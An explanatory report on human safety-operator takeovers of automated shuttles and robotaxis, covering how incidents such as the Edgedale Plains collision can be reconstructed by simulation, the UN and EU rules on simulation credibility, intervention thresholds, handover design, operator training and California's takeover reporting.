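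The simulated driver estimates the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead from its apparent size and how fast that size is growing, so it misses slow changes far away. It then generates many paths that the other vehicle might take, favouring those that obey the rules, such as staying in lane, until the other vehicle breaks them. A measure of surprise builds up as the simulated driver's current plan looks more likely to end badly. When surprise reaches a threshold, the simulated driver compares a limited number of new plans and chooses the best compromise between avoiding a collision, keeping its speed, staying in lane and not braking or steering too hard.

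In one run, two cars were travelling at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front one braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds for surprise to reach the threshold, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds. With a different gap or speed, the same model gives a different total, and the simulated driver sometimes swerves as well.

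Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict and then tested it on a third. The third came from a driving-simulator study in Canada, in which a car turned right at a red light into the path of drivers who had priority. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the drivers'. Like the drivers, it avoided most collisions when the other car started from a standstill but often crashed when that car turned without stopping.

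A simulation of a takeover should reproduce human drivers' failures. When Schumann and colleagues removed the gradual build-up of surprise from their simulated driver, it responded at once and avoided every collision in the harder version of the test. If the drivers around a simulated robotaxi reacted that quickly, they would avoid it almost regardless of what it did, and the takeover would seem unnecessary.

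The model's behaviour also varies from run to run, so engineers could repeat a simulation 100 times and report how many runs ended in contact, a step towards the probabilities that Schwall and colleagues wanted in 2020. The runs still vary less than real people do, because every run uses the same driver. About a tenth of the participants in the harder test crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model does not simulate such drivers.

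Its use after a takeover is also limited because the simulated driver assumes that the other vehicle will not react to it, and the tests involved only one other vehicle. At Mountain View, at least three vehicles were involved, including a motorcycle. Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its system avoids crashes, but has not said whether it also uses ReD to simulate the traffic after a takeover. The company has released research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can test this kind of model, unlike the proprietary models of 2020.

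ReD represents someone who is already driving, whereas a safety operator has to predict both the automated car and the traffic, and may be surprised by either. In Punggol in January, the operator's own shuttle behaved unexpectedly. To simulate that takeover, engineers would need to model what the operator expected the system to do, which depends on training and on the previous hours at the wheel.

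### Simulating takeovers since 2025

If engineers let the surrounding traffic behave more freely in simulation, the event they want to study may not happen. *DRARL* (2025), which uses disengagements to train driving software, notes that recorded road users cannot react when the automated car does something new, so the software may learn to handle only that one recording. It adds that road users who can react may no longer do whatever caused the takeover. At Mountain View, a simulated driver in the left lane might have waited behind the truck, and the automated car would have had nothing to avoid. *DRARL* uses the reason for the disengagement to build the simulation, so that the difficulty remains.

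Waymo's 2020 method partly avoids this problem because it keeps the recorded behaviour up to the takeover. By then, the car at Mountain View had already begun to merge. The method is less suited to finding out what would have happened if the operator had taken over earlier, before the hazard developed.

Generative models may help with the other difficulty, that the sensors recorded the scene only from the path the car took. In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that generates the scene in response to the car's movements. Engineers can use it to explore alternatives, such as whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. But if the simulated car gets a view behind a parked lorry that the real one never had, the model has to generate what is there without a recording of it. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) tests such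 predictions in an ordinary simulator, where researchers can rerun the same scene with only the car's movement changed and see what happens.

Engineers can also vary the takeover instead of removing it. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) simulates drivers who receive a takeover request and records whether and when they respond and whether the car leaves its lane. A takeover counts as delayed if it comes at least 1.77 seconds after the request. In one test case, the driver took over after 2.27 seconds and the car stayed in its lane.

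Waymo's published comparison for Mountain View covers only the test driver's lane change and no takeover. Waymo could also have simulated the driver taking over and braking without leaving the lane. If that also avoided both vehicles, the lesson for test drivers would be to brake first and check the mirror before changing lanes, which is easier to teach than when not to take over.

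## When a simulation is good evidence about an incident

A simulation of an incident is good evidence if the people who ran it can show how well their tool predicts known outcomes and how much the result changes when they change their assumptions. LTA published neither for the Edgedale Plains simulation. Even if the result were certain, it would cover only the end of one lane change. It would not show whether the system was right to change lanes or whether the shuttle could run without an operator.

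### What the UN rules ask of a simulation

The main international standard for judging such simulations comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that writes technical rules for vehicles. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving systems and a corresponding UN Regulation on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

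In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London describes the draft global regulation. Manufacturers must document what their simulation tools can be used for and the tools' limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also estimate numerical errors and explain any difference between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum level of realism, but quality should be in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and benefits from such rules.

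The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out a similar scheme in more detail for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. An investigator can ask the same questions about a reconstruction.

One question is whether the simulation tool suits the purpose. The assessment has to define the "envelope" within which the tool can support a decision. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, lets carmakers assume "perfect perception" in its virtual crash-avoidance tests. That assumption is reasonable when testing whether a car can steer round a dummy it has detected. It would be useless for reconstructing the Edgedale Plains incident, because a shuttle with perfect perception would not have detected the object or started to change lanes.

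Manufacturers must also validate the tool by comparing its results with reality and justifying the size of the difference they accept. An error of 20 centimetres hardly matters when a car follows another at 30 metres, but it could be the difference between clearing a divider and hitting it. If a model includes randomness, manufacturers must state how much its results vary and be able to reproduce any run exactly.

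The European Commission's regulation also covers staff, because people who don't know a tool's limits may misread its results. The manufacturer has to show that both the team that validates the tool and the team that uses it are competent. If the manufacturer relies on another organisation's software or data, it must explain why it trusts them. In Punggol, this would apply to any software or data ComfortDelGro took from Pony.ai.

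Finally, manufacturers must store every version of the tool that produced evidence for approval, and trace each result to the set-up that produced it. An investigator also needs the driving software to be stored, because the company may have replaced the version involved in the incident by the time somebody questions a reconstruction. Avride released three updates in less than three months.

### Where the rules stood in December 2026

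Neither UN text applied to the Punggol trial in January, and neither sets rules for accident investigations. The global regulation does not take effect by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that has signed the underlying 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of the regulation into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so tells the forum why in writing.

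The corresponding regulation, No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. It was therefore still pending in early December and could come into force at the end of January 2027.

Officials are also still working out how to apply the two texts. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's papers, lists a new workshop on applying the texts in practice, which first met on 15 October 2026. It also lists plans for a second phase of work on the credibility and testing provisions. Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them.

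A separate workshop in May considered virtual testing for vehicle rules in general. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors should have. An investigator can therefore use the framework's questions to assess a simulation, but there is no agreed threshold for accepting it. London suggests that the draft avoided an accuracy threshold because a simulation's accuracy depends entirely on how its users configure it, which makes tools very hard to compare. An industry group is trying to develop standard measures.

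### Sensor recordings from the wrong place

The mismatch between the recorded sensor data and the simulated vehicle's view is unusually large when the takeover ends in a collision. At Edgedale Plains, the real shuttle stopped at the divider, while the simulated one drove past it and resumed its course. At 40 km/h, the simulated shuttle would be 22 metres beyond the real one after two seconds, on a stretch of road that the sensors had recorded only from farther back.

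Engineers can fill the gap with a generative model such as Waymo's, but must then show that the driving software responds to the model's output as it would to real sensor data. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) checks such models against an ordinary simulator, where the correct outcome is known but is itself simulated.

A company could check a simulation's accuracy on a test track by driving the same lane change twice, letting it finish once and interrupting it the other time. Engineers would then use only the interrupted recording to predict how the lane change would have ended, and compare their prediction with the completed drive. To reproduce the circumstances at Edgedale Plains, they could insert a false object into the system's data.

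### Software that gives different answers

A driving system runs many programs at once, and they may not finish in the same order every time. The planning software might receive an obstacle's position a tenth of a second later in one run than in another, and a vehicle at 40 km/h moves 1.1 metres in that time. The delay usually makes no difference, but if the system is close to the threshold for changing lanes, it may change lanes in one run and brake in the next.

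Newer designs may make incidents harder to investigate. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN forum's experts to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the behaviour of these systems can be hard to reproduce, and the root cause of an accident can be hard to find. Even if an engineer can rerun such a model, they may not be able to explain why it produced a particular path.

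The simplest check is to start the simulation several seconds before the takeover and see whether the software detects the same object and begins the same lane change at about the same time as it did on the road. If it does so in only 70 of 100 runs, the investigators should report that figure, because the other 30 runs did not reproduce something they know happened.

Investigators can also test the simulation on lane changes that nobody interrupted, by hiding the second half of each recording and comparing it with what the simulation predicts. If 300 such predictions in a row were correct, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1% for lane changes of that kind. This test is easier than simulating what would have happened without a takeover, because the vehicle followed the path the system had chosen and the recorded sensor data still match that path.

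### A false object that stays or disappears

The result at Edgedale Plains may depend on what the false object would have done next. As the shuttle moved and its view changed, the object could have stayed where it was, shifted or disappeared. A reflection might have vanished once the shuttle was no longer in line with the reflecting surface. If a heading error had misplaced a post, the post would have seemed to slide back towards the kerb as the shuttle approached, because such an error displaces closer objects less. An error of one degree displaces an object by only 17 centimetres at 10 metres.

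If the object disappeared halfway through the lane change, the system might have carried on or returned to its original lane, which could be more dangerous near a divider. On 6 November, a shuttle in this fleet did break off a lane change halfway, although it did so to let another vehicle pass. If the object instead seemed to move into the new lane, the system might have braked or swerved again.

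An engineer who only replays the recording gets one of these outcomes without choosing it. It would be better to simulate all of them and use the sensor data to judge which is most likely.

### Approximate steering and simulated drivers

A simulated vehicle moves according to simplified equations for its weight, tyres, steering and brakes. In the invented lane change described earlier, the simulated car passes the divider with about 45 centimetres to spare. If the real car runs a fifth of a second behind its planned path because the steering takes time to respond, the gap shrinks to about 31 centimetres. If the map also places the divider 30 centimetres from its true position, that could leave only about 1 centimetre.

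The EU regulation distinguishes "open loop" tests, in which the surrounding traffic follows a recording, from "closed loop" tests, in which it responds to the vehicle. At Edgedale Plains, any driver in the next lane would have been reacting to a shuttle that stopped at a divider, so an open-loop replay may put that driver's car in the wrong position within a second or two. A closed-loop test also has errors, because even Schumann and colleagues' simulated driver does not represent people who never react. Neither problem arises if the next lane was empty, but LTA has not said whether it was.

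### What to vary and what to publish

A reconstruction of the January collision should cover the uncertainties that could change its result.

| Input | Versions to simulate |
|---|---|
| False object | Stays in place, shifts, or disappears partway through the lane change |
| Position of shuttle and divider | As recorded, then closer and further apart within the known measurement error |
| Steering, brakes and tyres | The range of delays and grip measured on the real shuttle |
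| Driving software | The version in use that day, with small differences in timing |
| Traffic in the next lane, if any | Attentive, slow and inattentive drivers |
| Operator | No takeover; takeover to finish the lane change; takeover to brake |

The last row would help show whether the takeover itself was the problem or only the way it was completed.

Along with the inputs, the investigators should publish:

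- who ran the simulation, and with which software version
- how closely it reproduced the drive before the takeover
- how many runs ended in a collision, how severe each was, and which inputs they had in common
- the smallest gap between the shuttle and anything else in each run

The size of the gap matters because a run that clears the divider by 2 centimetres is weak evidence of safety. European Commission research, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving slightly better than time to collision, scoring 0.883 against 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The equivalent for Edgedale Plains would be the distance to the divider.

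### What "likely" could mean

In an invented example, investigators run the simulation 1,000 times without a takeover, varying these inputs each time. The shuttle finishes the lane change safely in 960 runs and collides in 40. The investigators could say that a safe outcome was 96% likely, given their model and the range of inputs they chose.

The sampling error is small. The standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04/1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 95% to 97%. Running the simulation 100,000 times would narrow that interval but would not correct an unrealistic steering model, which would affect every run in the same way.

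The mix of inputs could matter much more. Imagine that the false object disappeared in 800 of the runs, all of them safe, and stayed in the other 200, which include all 40 collisions. If *w* is the probability that the object would have stayed, the chance of a safe outcome is

1 − 0.2*w*.

The investigators' mix assumes *w* is 0.2, which gives a 96% chance. The chance falls to 90% if the object was as likely to stay as to disappear, and to 80% if it was certain to stay. All three could be called "likely", but they have different implications for the software. Publishing only the total would hide that every collision had the same cause.

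Whether the takeover was the right decision also depends on what probability "likely" means. If the shuttle had a 4% chance of a collision when left alone, taking over raised the risk only if more than 4% of takeovers at that point end in a collision. If "likely" meant a 60% chance of avoiding a collision, the risk without a takeover would be 40%, and an operator with a 30% chance of hitting the divider would still have been right to take over, assuming equally severe collisions. LTA's wording is compatible with a risk of either 4% or 40%.

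Even an exact percentage would not show that the takeover was unreasonable, because the operator did not know at the time that the detection was false or what the system planned to do.

### Avoiding a collision, deciding correctly and driving safely alone

The simulation supports LTA's claim that the shuttle would probably have avoided the divider. LTA's statement that the shuttle "correctly" changed lanes is about the decision rather than the outcome, and it needs a different kind of evidence. A bad decision can end well, since a driver who changes lanes without checking the mirror usually doesn't crash.

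To judge the decision, investigators would have to know what the system had taken into account. They could test this by repeating the simulation with a motorcycle in the next lane. If the shuttle waited for the motorcycle to pass, its lane change in January was probably based on what it had detected. If it moved over anyway, the decision was dangerous, and the safe outcome would have depended on the lane being empty. They could also check whether slowing down in the original lane would have been safer.

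A system could pass every simulated lane change around an object that isn't there and still fail a test of whether it should have reacted at all. The EU regulation treats false and missed detections as possible causes of unreasonable risk, even when no component has failed. It also requires a test with an object in the lane that the vehicle could safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. The vehicle must not begin emergency braking harder than 5 metres per second squared in response.

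Safety without an operator is a much larger claim, because it covers everything the vehicle might meet. The EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. One lane change provides almost no evidence about whether a vehicle meets that standard. The 96% in the invented example describes uncertainty about one event, so investigators could use it as a general rate only after simulating many different lane changes. Even 96% could be alarming as a general rate. If a shuttle made such a lane change every 1,000 km and each had a 4% chance of ending in a collision, the Singapore fleet would have had seven or eight collisions from this cause alone over its 189,300 km.

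An operator may also have prevented other collisions on the same roads. A vehicle that would have been safer without its operator on 17 January might have needed one on 5 November. Under the EU regulation, a fully automated vehicle with a driver's seat may switch between automated and manual driving only at a standstill, so nobody could take over to correct a mistake while it was moving. To approve such a vehicle, authorities need evidence from many simulations, track tests and real drives, and an audit of how the company manages safety.

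### Who should run the simulation

The developer usually has to take part because it has the software, the computers to run it on and the engineers who understand it. An outside team that wrote its own version of the driving system would be simulating a different vehicle. But the developer also benefits if the result shows that the human was at fault, and it can influence the result without falsifying anything, for example by choosing the version in which the false object disappears.

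The regulator is more independent but may not be neutral either. LTA authorised the Punggol trial and then reviewed the collision together with ComfortDelGro. A finding that the system was unsafe would have cast doubt on LTA's approval of the trial. There is no sign that this affected the result, but a separate investigator would not have had the problem.

The US National Transportation Safety Board is separate in this sense, because it neither approves vehicles nor writes the rules for them. In the Tempe case it could criticise the safety operator, Uber and the state of Arizona in the same report. It still depends on data and expertise from companies, which take part in its investigations as "parties", but the Board's own staff write the analysis. In 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to the investigation of another fatal crash because the company had released incomplete information about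 the crash.

An outside physical test can also support an interested party's simulation, as Thatcham Research's did for Volvo's in the Tempe case.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors whose main purpose is to identify and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, without assigning blame. They resemble the Board in this, and a specialised inspectorate could develop the skills to question a simulation. But the transport secretary appoints them and is also responsible for authorising the vehicles, so they are less separate from the regulator than the Board is. The Act also ties their role to authorised vehicles. A prototype on trial with a safety operator would probably fall outside that role, so an incident in Britain like the one at Edgedale Plains might not get an independent investigation.

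An investigator without the software can still control the test. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE proposed in April 2026 that authorities approving a vehicle should be able to request evidence on situations the manufacturer had not tested, and decide whether the manufacturer needs to vary the ones it had. After an incident, an investigator could likewise choose the inputs, watch the developer run them and keep all the output. The investigator could also include some uninterrupted lane changes without telling the developer how they ended, then compare the simulation's predictions with what happened.

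### Simulations that nobody publishes

Even with independent investigators, the published results will be biased if companies release only those that favour them. Suppose a developer simulates 20 disputed takeovers and finds that its system would have been safe in 12 and crashed in eight. If it publishes only the 12, each result may be accurate, but the system will appear to have been safe every time. Waymo chose to publicise its favourable result for Mountain View in 2018. Schwall and colleagues later published every takeover from Waymo's 2019 driving around Phoenix after which the simulation predicted a contact, which makes their totals much more informative than any single case.

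Crash reports leave out successful takeovers, and the same omission can bias simulations against operators, even if investigators publish every simulation they run. Suppose that out of 100 takeovers, ten prevent a collision, two cause one and the rest make no difference. Investigators simulate the two that caused collisions and correctly find that the vehicle would have been safer without the takeover. They never examine the ten that prevented collisions, because there was no incident to report. Singapore has so far published one such simulation, for a takeover that ended in a collision.

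## What the cases imply for the design of trials

Trial designers have to work from the few incidents that companies and regulators have made public. Six of these cover most of the ways a takeover, or the lack of one, can go wrong.

| Incident | Real danger? | System | Operator | Result | Simulation published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, March 2018 | Yes, a pedestrian | Held back emergency braking for a second | Looked away until about a second before impact | Pedestrian killed | Only of Volvo's own braking system |
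| Mountain View, October 2018 | Yes, a merging car | Tracked the car and a motorcycle | Took over and changed lanes | Motorcyclist injured | Result only |
| Dallas, December 2025 | Yes, a van alongside | Changed lanes into the van | No attempt reported | Side of van hit | No |
| Edgedale Plains, January 2026 | None known | Changed lanes for a false detection | Took over partway | Shuttle hit a divider | Result only |
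| Punggol Field Walk, November 2026 | Yes, a child at a crossing | Braked and steered away | Braked and steered further | No contact | No |
| Phoenix, Waymo test car | None known | Braked hard | No attempt reported | Operator off work for more than 150 days | No |

In Tempe and Dallas, an earlier takeover would probably have helped. In Mountain View and at Edgedale Plains, the operator took over by steering, and the takeover led to the collision. A company that told its operators to intervene more readily might therefore prevent collisions like the one in Dallas but cause more like the one at Edgedale Plains.

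In most of the cases, the operator also lacked some information, such as the motorcycle's presence in Mountain View, the reason for the lane change at Edgedale Plains, or whether the car in Dallas had allowed for the van. Like the crash reports, the table leaves out most takeovers that went well.

### When an operator should step in

The inequality given earlier treats all collisions as equally bad. A more general version weighs how much harm each would do. Let *p* be the chance that the system is about to cause harm, *w* the harm if it does, and *a* the expected harm from taking over. Leaving the system alone has an expected harm of *p* × *w*. If a takeover always prevents the harm the system would have caused, its own expected harm is just *a*. Taking over is better when *pw* > *a*, or

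*p* > *a*/*w*.

This example uses invented numbers to show how far the threshold can move. A scraped bumper counts as 1 unit of harm and a collision that injures someone counts as 20. On a clear road, the operator thinks the system may have missed a stationary car ahead. Braking has a 1% chance of causing a minor collision from behind. With *a* at 0.01 and *w* at 20, the threshold is one in 2,000, so the operator should brake on the slightest suspicion.

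Suppose the vehicle is halfway through a lane change beside a divider, and steering back has a 30% chance of causing a minor collision. If the worst the system could cause is also a minor collision, *w* is 1 and the threshold is 30%. If there is a motorcyclist in the next lane, *w* is 20 and the threshold falls to 1.5%. The takeover is equally difficult in both cases, but whether it is worthwhile depends on what is in the next lane, which the operator can check in the mirror.

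Here *p* is the chance of harm, which can be much lower than the chance of an error. A lane change "without an obvious reason", as LTA put it, suggests an error, but a mistaken move into an empty lane seldom hurts anyone unless it is the start of a steering fault. It is therefore better for an operator to ask whether anyone is in the car's path than why the car is making the move, and the first question is usually quicker to answer.

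Takeovers also sometimes come too late. If a takeover prevents the harm only in a proportion *e* of cases, its expected harm is *a* + (1 − *e*)*pw*, and the threshold becomes *a*/(*ew*). When half of takeovers come too late, the 30% threshold doubles to 60%. Once hard braking is under way, *e* is close to zero, so intervening achieves almost nothing.

Operators can't do this arithmetic at the wheel, but a company can do it beforehand and turn the results into a few instructions. It can estimate *p* from its logs. If 200 unexplained lane changes into an apparently empty lane included two that would have caused harm, *p* is about 1% for such lane changes. The instructions might be to brake whenever in doubt on a straight road, leave a lane change alone if the next lane is clear, and finish one already past the halfway point unless someone is in the way.

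The argument against such instructions is that operators have to remember and apply them in a second or two, whereas "if in doubt, take over" needs no thought. An operator who follows the simpler rule is also easier to defend afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested either approach on trained operators. Based on the numbers, it seems better to keep the simple rule for braking but drop it for steering.

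### How control should pass

At Edgedale Plains, the officer's takeover switched the system off at once. This method's great advantage is that it works whatever has gone wrong, including a fault in the steering. It is also easy to understand, because one person is driving from then on. But an operator who only wants to slow the vehicle must also take over the steering, in whatever position the system left it.

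In a brake-only takeover, the operator would brake while the system kept steering along its planned path. In the invented lane change described earlier, the car's path clears the line of the divider about 9 metres after the midpoint, with 6 metres to spare. If the operator brakes at 4 metres per second squared at the midpoint and the system keeps to that path, the car stops after about 15 metres, in the new lane with the divider beside it, and the operator has gained time to think.

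This method fails when the steering is the problem, as it was when the Munich van's software lost its connection partway through a manoeuvre. Turning the wheel would therefore still have to switch the system off completely. Operators might also forget which kind of takeover they had made. In most cars, pressing the brake cancels cruise control, and an operator used to that could assume the system had stopped steering too. A clear sound when control of the steering passes between the system and the operator would reduce this risk.

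Shared steering adds the operator's input to the system's and fades out the system's part over perhaps a second. This could soften the change in steering response that caused trouble for the Stanford drivers. It works well when both are steering the same way, as the system and operator did at Punggol Field Walk, but it can be dangerous when they disagree. If the system steers left around an object and the operator steers right to undo the lane change, an equal blend sends the car roughly straight ahead, which was the worst choice in the invented example.

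Brake-only takeover looks most promising for slow shuttles on fixed routes, but the published cases offer no evidence for it because they describe only takeovers that ended automated driving. A company could compare the three methods on a closed circuit by inserting a false object into the system's data and counting how many drivers avoid a foam barrier with each method. The test would also have to include some real steering faults, or brake-only takeover would look better than it is.

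### What the operator should see

A screen showing the detected object and the planned path might have prevented the January collision. The officer would have seen that the system had mistakenly detected an object on an empty stretch of road and was about to make a harmless manoeuvre around it and back. In Mountain View, a screen could have shown the motorcycle.

But operators have to look away from the road to read a screen. A one-second glance takes up a quarter of a four-second lane change, and a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 11 metres during that glance. Operators may also start to watch the screen instead of the road, and the screen won't show a hazard the system has missed. In Dallas, an operator who noticed that the van was missing from the screen would have had a clear warning, but if the van was on the screen, the display would have falsely reassured the operator.

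The Munich researchers suggest showing operators how confident the system is, but this has a similar weakness. Avride's system had high confidence in its inaccurate manoeuvres, so a confidence reading would have encouraged the operators not to intervene.

Spoken announcements avoid some of these problems. Before a lane change that isn't urgent, the system could announce "moving left, object ahead" and wait two seconds. The operator could check the lane without looking down, and could reject the move while the vehicle was still travelling straight. At 40 km/h, the system would have to detect the object 22 metres earlier to allow for the wait, so it could not do this in an emergency. Operators would also stop noticing frequent announcements. A company could leave them out when the map shows the reason for a manoeuvre, such as a junction or a bus stop.

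The best arrangement may be a spoken warning for the operator and a detailed screen for a second person or for review after the shift. A company could test this by switching on the spoken warnings for a randomly chosen half of its shifts and comparing needless takeovers, missed takeovers and the time operators spend looking away from the road.

### Practice takeovers and familiarisation

Operators learn slowly from ordinary shifts because odd manoeuvres are rare. ComfortDelGro's five shuttles drove 54,400 km in automated mode between January and September 2026, and the company had 12 operators in September. If all 12 worked throughout and shared the driving equally, each supervised about 500 km a month. If a shuttle made an unexplained lane change once every 500 km, a made-up rate for illustration, an operator would see about one a month and have a 37% chance of seeing none in the first month.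 The collision at Edgedale Plains happened about a month after testing began.

The length of a familiarisation phase in weeks is therefore a poor measure of what operators have learned. A company could instead show every operator a video of each odd manoeuvre by any vehicle in the fleet. Each of the 12 operators would then see about 12 videos a month. The instructor could pause the video at the first movement, ask whether to take over, and then show how the manoeuvre ended. This would teach judgement but not the physical skill of taking over.

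Operators need practice on a closed circuit, such as the one LTA uses to test shuttles at CETRAN. An instructor could trigger both dangerous and harmless manoeuvres without telling the trainee which was coming. If every exercise called for a takeover, trainees would learn to take over every time. The instructor should count both missed takeovers and unnecessary ones. A trainee who handles 29 dangerous manoeuvres in a row correctly has shown, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 10% on exercises of that kind.

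Practice helped drivers take over faster in experiments, but speed doesn't help when the takeover is unnecessary. Practice may even make operators too ready to intervene. Closed-circuit exercises also cost money and take vehicles out of service.

Training operators on public roads also carries risks. CNA reports that two of the seven incidents in Singapore's first quarterly report involved vehicles being used for this training. One braked at a green light in August, and another crossed two lanes in quick succession in November. A second ComfortDelGro vehicle broke off its own lane change in the November incident. The accounts don't make clear whether the trainees contributed to either incident, but both affected other drivers.

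In a statement reported by The Straits Times, the drivers' union and associations asked that operators be given enough time to learn the system. One way to do this would be to end the familiarisation phase for each operator once they have passed the exercises, rather than on one date for the whole service.

### Monitoring attention

The Tempe collision is the strongest argument for a camera that sounds a chime when an operator looks away. Unlike a later review of the video, a chime can prevent a collision. It will sometimes sound while the operator is checking a mirror, and operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore it, so a company has to tune its sensitivity as carefully as that of the vehicle's emergency braking.

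An instructor aboard could occasionally ask the operator what the vehicle will do next and record whether the answer was right. This would find mistaken expectations like those of the drivers in Volvo's experiments, which a camera would not have detected. Wrong answers would reveal both too much trust in the vehicle and too little. The questions might distract the operator, so the instructor should ask them only on quiet stretches.

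After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to having a second person aboard, who can watch the operator as well as the road. This roughly doubles staff costs, and the two people can distract each other or each assume that the other is watching. A second person makes most sense when a system is new to a city, because operators know least then about how it behaves there.

### What to record around each takeover

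Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) lists 34 questions that regulators should put to companies. The Center is an American consumer group. Two of its questions ask whether a vehicle saves enough data to find the root cause of an incident, and whether people with a direct interest can get at data from before it happened. For a takeover, enough data would include:

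- what the system had detected and what path it had planned, with the software version
- which control the operator used first, how hard and when
- where the operator was looking, and where their hands were
- the movements of nearby road users until several seconds after the takeover
- the operator's own reason for taking over

The operator should record the reason for taking over on the same day, before seeing any simulation. People who know how an event ended find it hard to remember how uncertain it looked. Such a record from the January case would have shown whether the officer had checked the next lane, which the published account leaves out.

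A log also has to show whether the safety operator or the automated system was driving throughout, not just at impact. The Center alleges that Tesla's vehicles switch their reported state from automatic to manual when a collision is imminent, but its checklist cites no source for this. Inconsistent labels can make even records kept in good faith misleading, as in Waymo's and Avride's collision reports.

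Companies may object that planned paths reveal how their software works, and operators may object that constant filming invites blame. A company could give the full record to the regulator and publish only a summary. It could also promise not to discipline operators for needless takeovers they report honestly. Without that promise, operators' explanations are likely to become brief and defensive.

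### What California used to count

From 2014, companies testing in California had to report their disengagements every year. The last annual release, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), describes these as cases when the safety driver took control because of "a technology failure or other concern". The reports exclude simulation, private roads, testing in other states and systems below SAE Level 3. They also exclude driving under a deployment permit, so most of Waymo's driving does not appear.

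Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that is critical of the industry, listed the figures for three companies.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The department says that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, so they don't show that Zoox's system is three times as good as Waymo's. The companies may test on different roads, give their operators different instructions and count disengagements differently. Waymo's cars around Phoenix disengaged at least once every 210 miles in 2019 if every routine switch to manual driving is included. The software has improved since then, but a gap of more than ninety times suggests that the California figure leaves out most routine switches.

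The California DMV has described the old rule in two ways. One description covers deactivations prompted by a technology failure or other concern. The other is much broader. The *Final Statement of Reasons* for the regulations adopted in April 2026 says that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that read the rule narrowly would have appeared safer than one that read it broadly.

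### What California counts now

The new regulations abolish disengagement reports, which the California DMV says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies testing with an operator must instead file a monthly report of every operator takeover caused by a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must give the time, place and cause in language a non-technical reader can understand. Reporting begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day the state adopted them.

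A precautionary takeover no longer counts against a company, but the state no longer learns of many informative takeovers. If an operator interrupted a lane change like the one at Edgedale Plains, the takeover might not appear in the data, because the system could probably have carried on. The company also decides which takeovers were responses to a failure, and it has an interest in finding few.

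Companies must also report their monthly test mileage and any hard braking. A braking event counts if the vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more. The report must give the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the gap was closing. This could become the best public source on false detections, although it will omit needless stops on slower city streets. But the department dropped a proposed requirement to explain what caused each event, after companies called it burdensome. A report could therefore list a pedestrian who was never there, with nothing to distinguish that event from an emergency stop for a real one.

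### Why a low takeover rate can mislead

When regulators or investors judge a company by its takeover rate, it can improve its score by telling operators to take over less often. The technology writer Brad Templeton (2019), in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, argued that the reports pushed companies towards practices that may be unsafe. He wrote that, in the public interest, the state should measure the safety of the testing and not the quality of the prototypes. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that his operators sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other drivers. He also believed that the metric led companies to test in easier places. Vogt had an interest in discrediting these figures because Cruise had to publish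 them, but the argument does not depend on that.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Two fleets use the same system, and each meets 100 odd manoeuvres, two of them dangerous. A dangerous manoeuvre ends in a collision half the time if nobody intervenes, and any takeover has a 0.1% chance of causing a collision.

| | Cautious operators | Restrained operators |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 100 | 20 |
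| Dangerous manoeuvres missed | 0 | 1 |
| Expected collisions from missed takeovers | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected collisions from takeovers | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total expected collisions | 0.1 | 0.52 |

The restrained operators take over one-fifth as often as the cautious ones and have about five times as many collisions. But if each takeover had a 5% chance of causing a collision, the expected number of collisions would be five for the cautious operators and 1.5 for the restrained ones. The takeover rates are the same in both scenarios, so they cannot show which fleet is safer.

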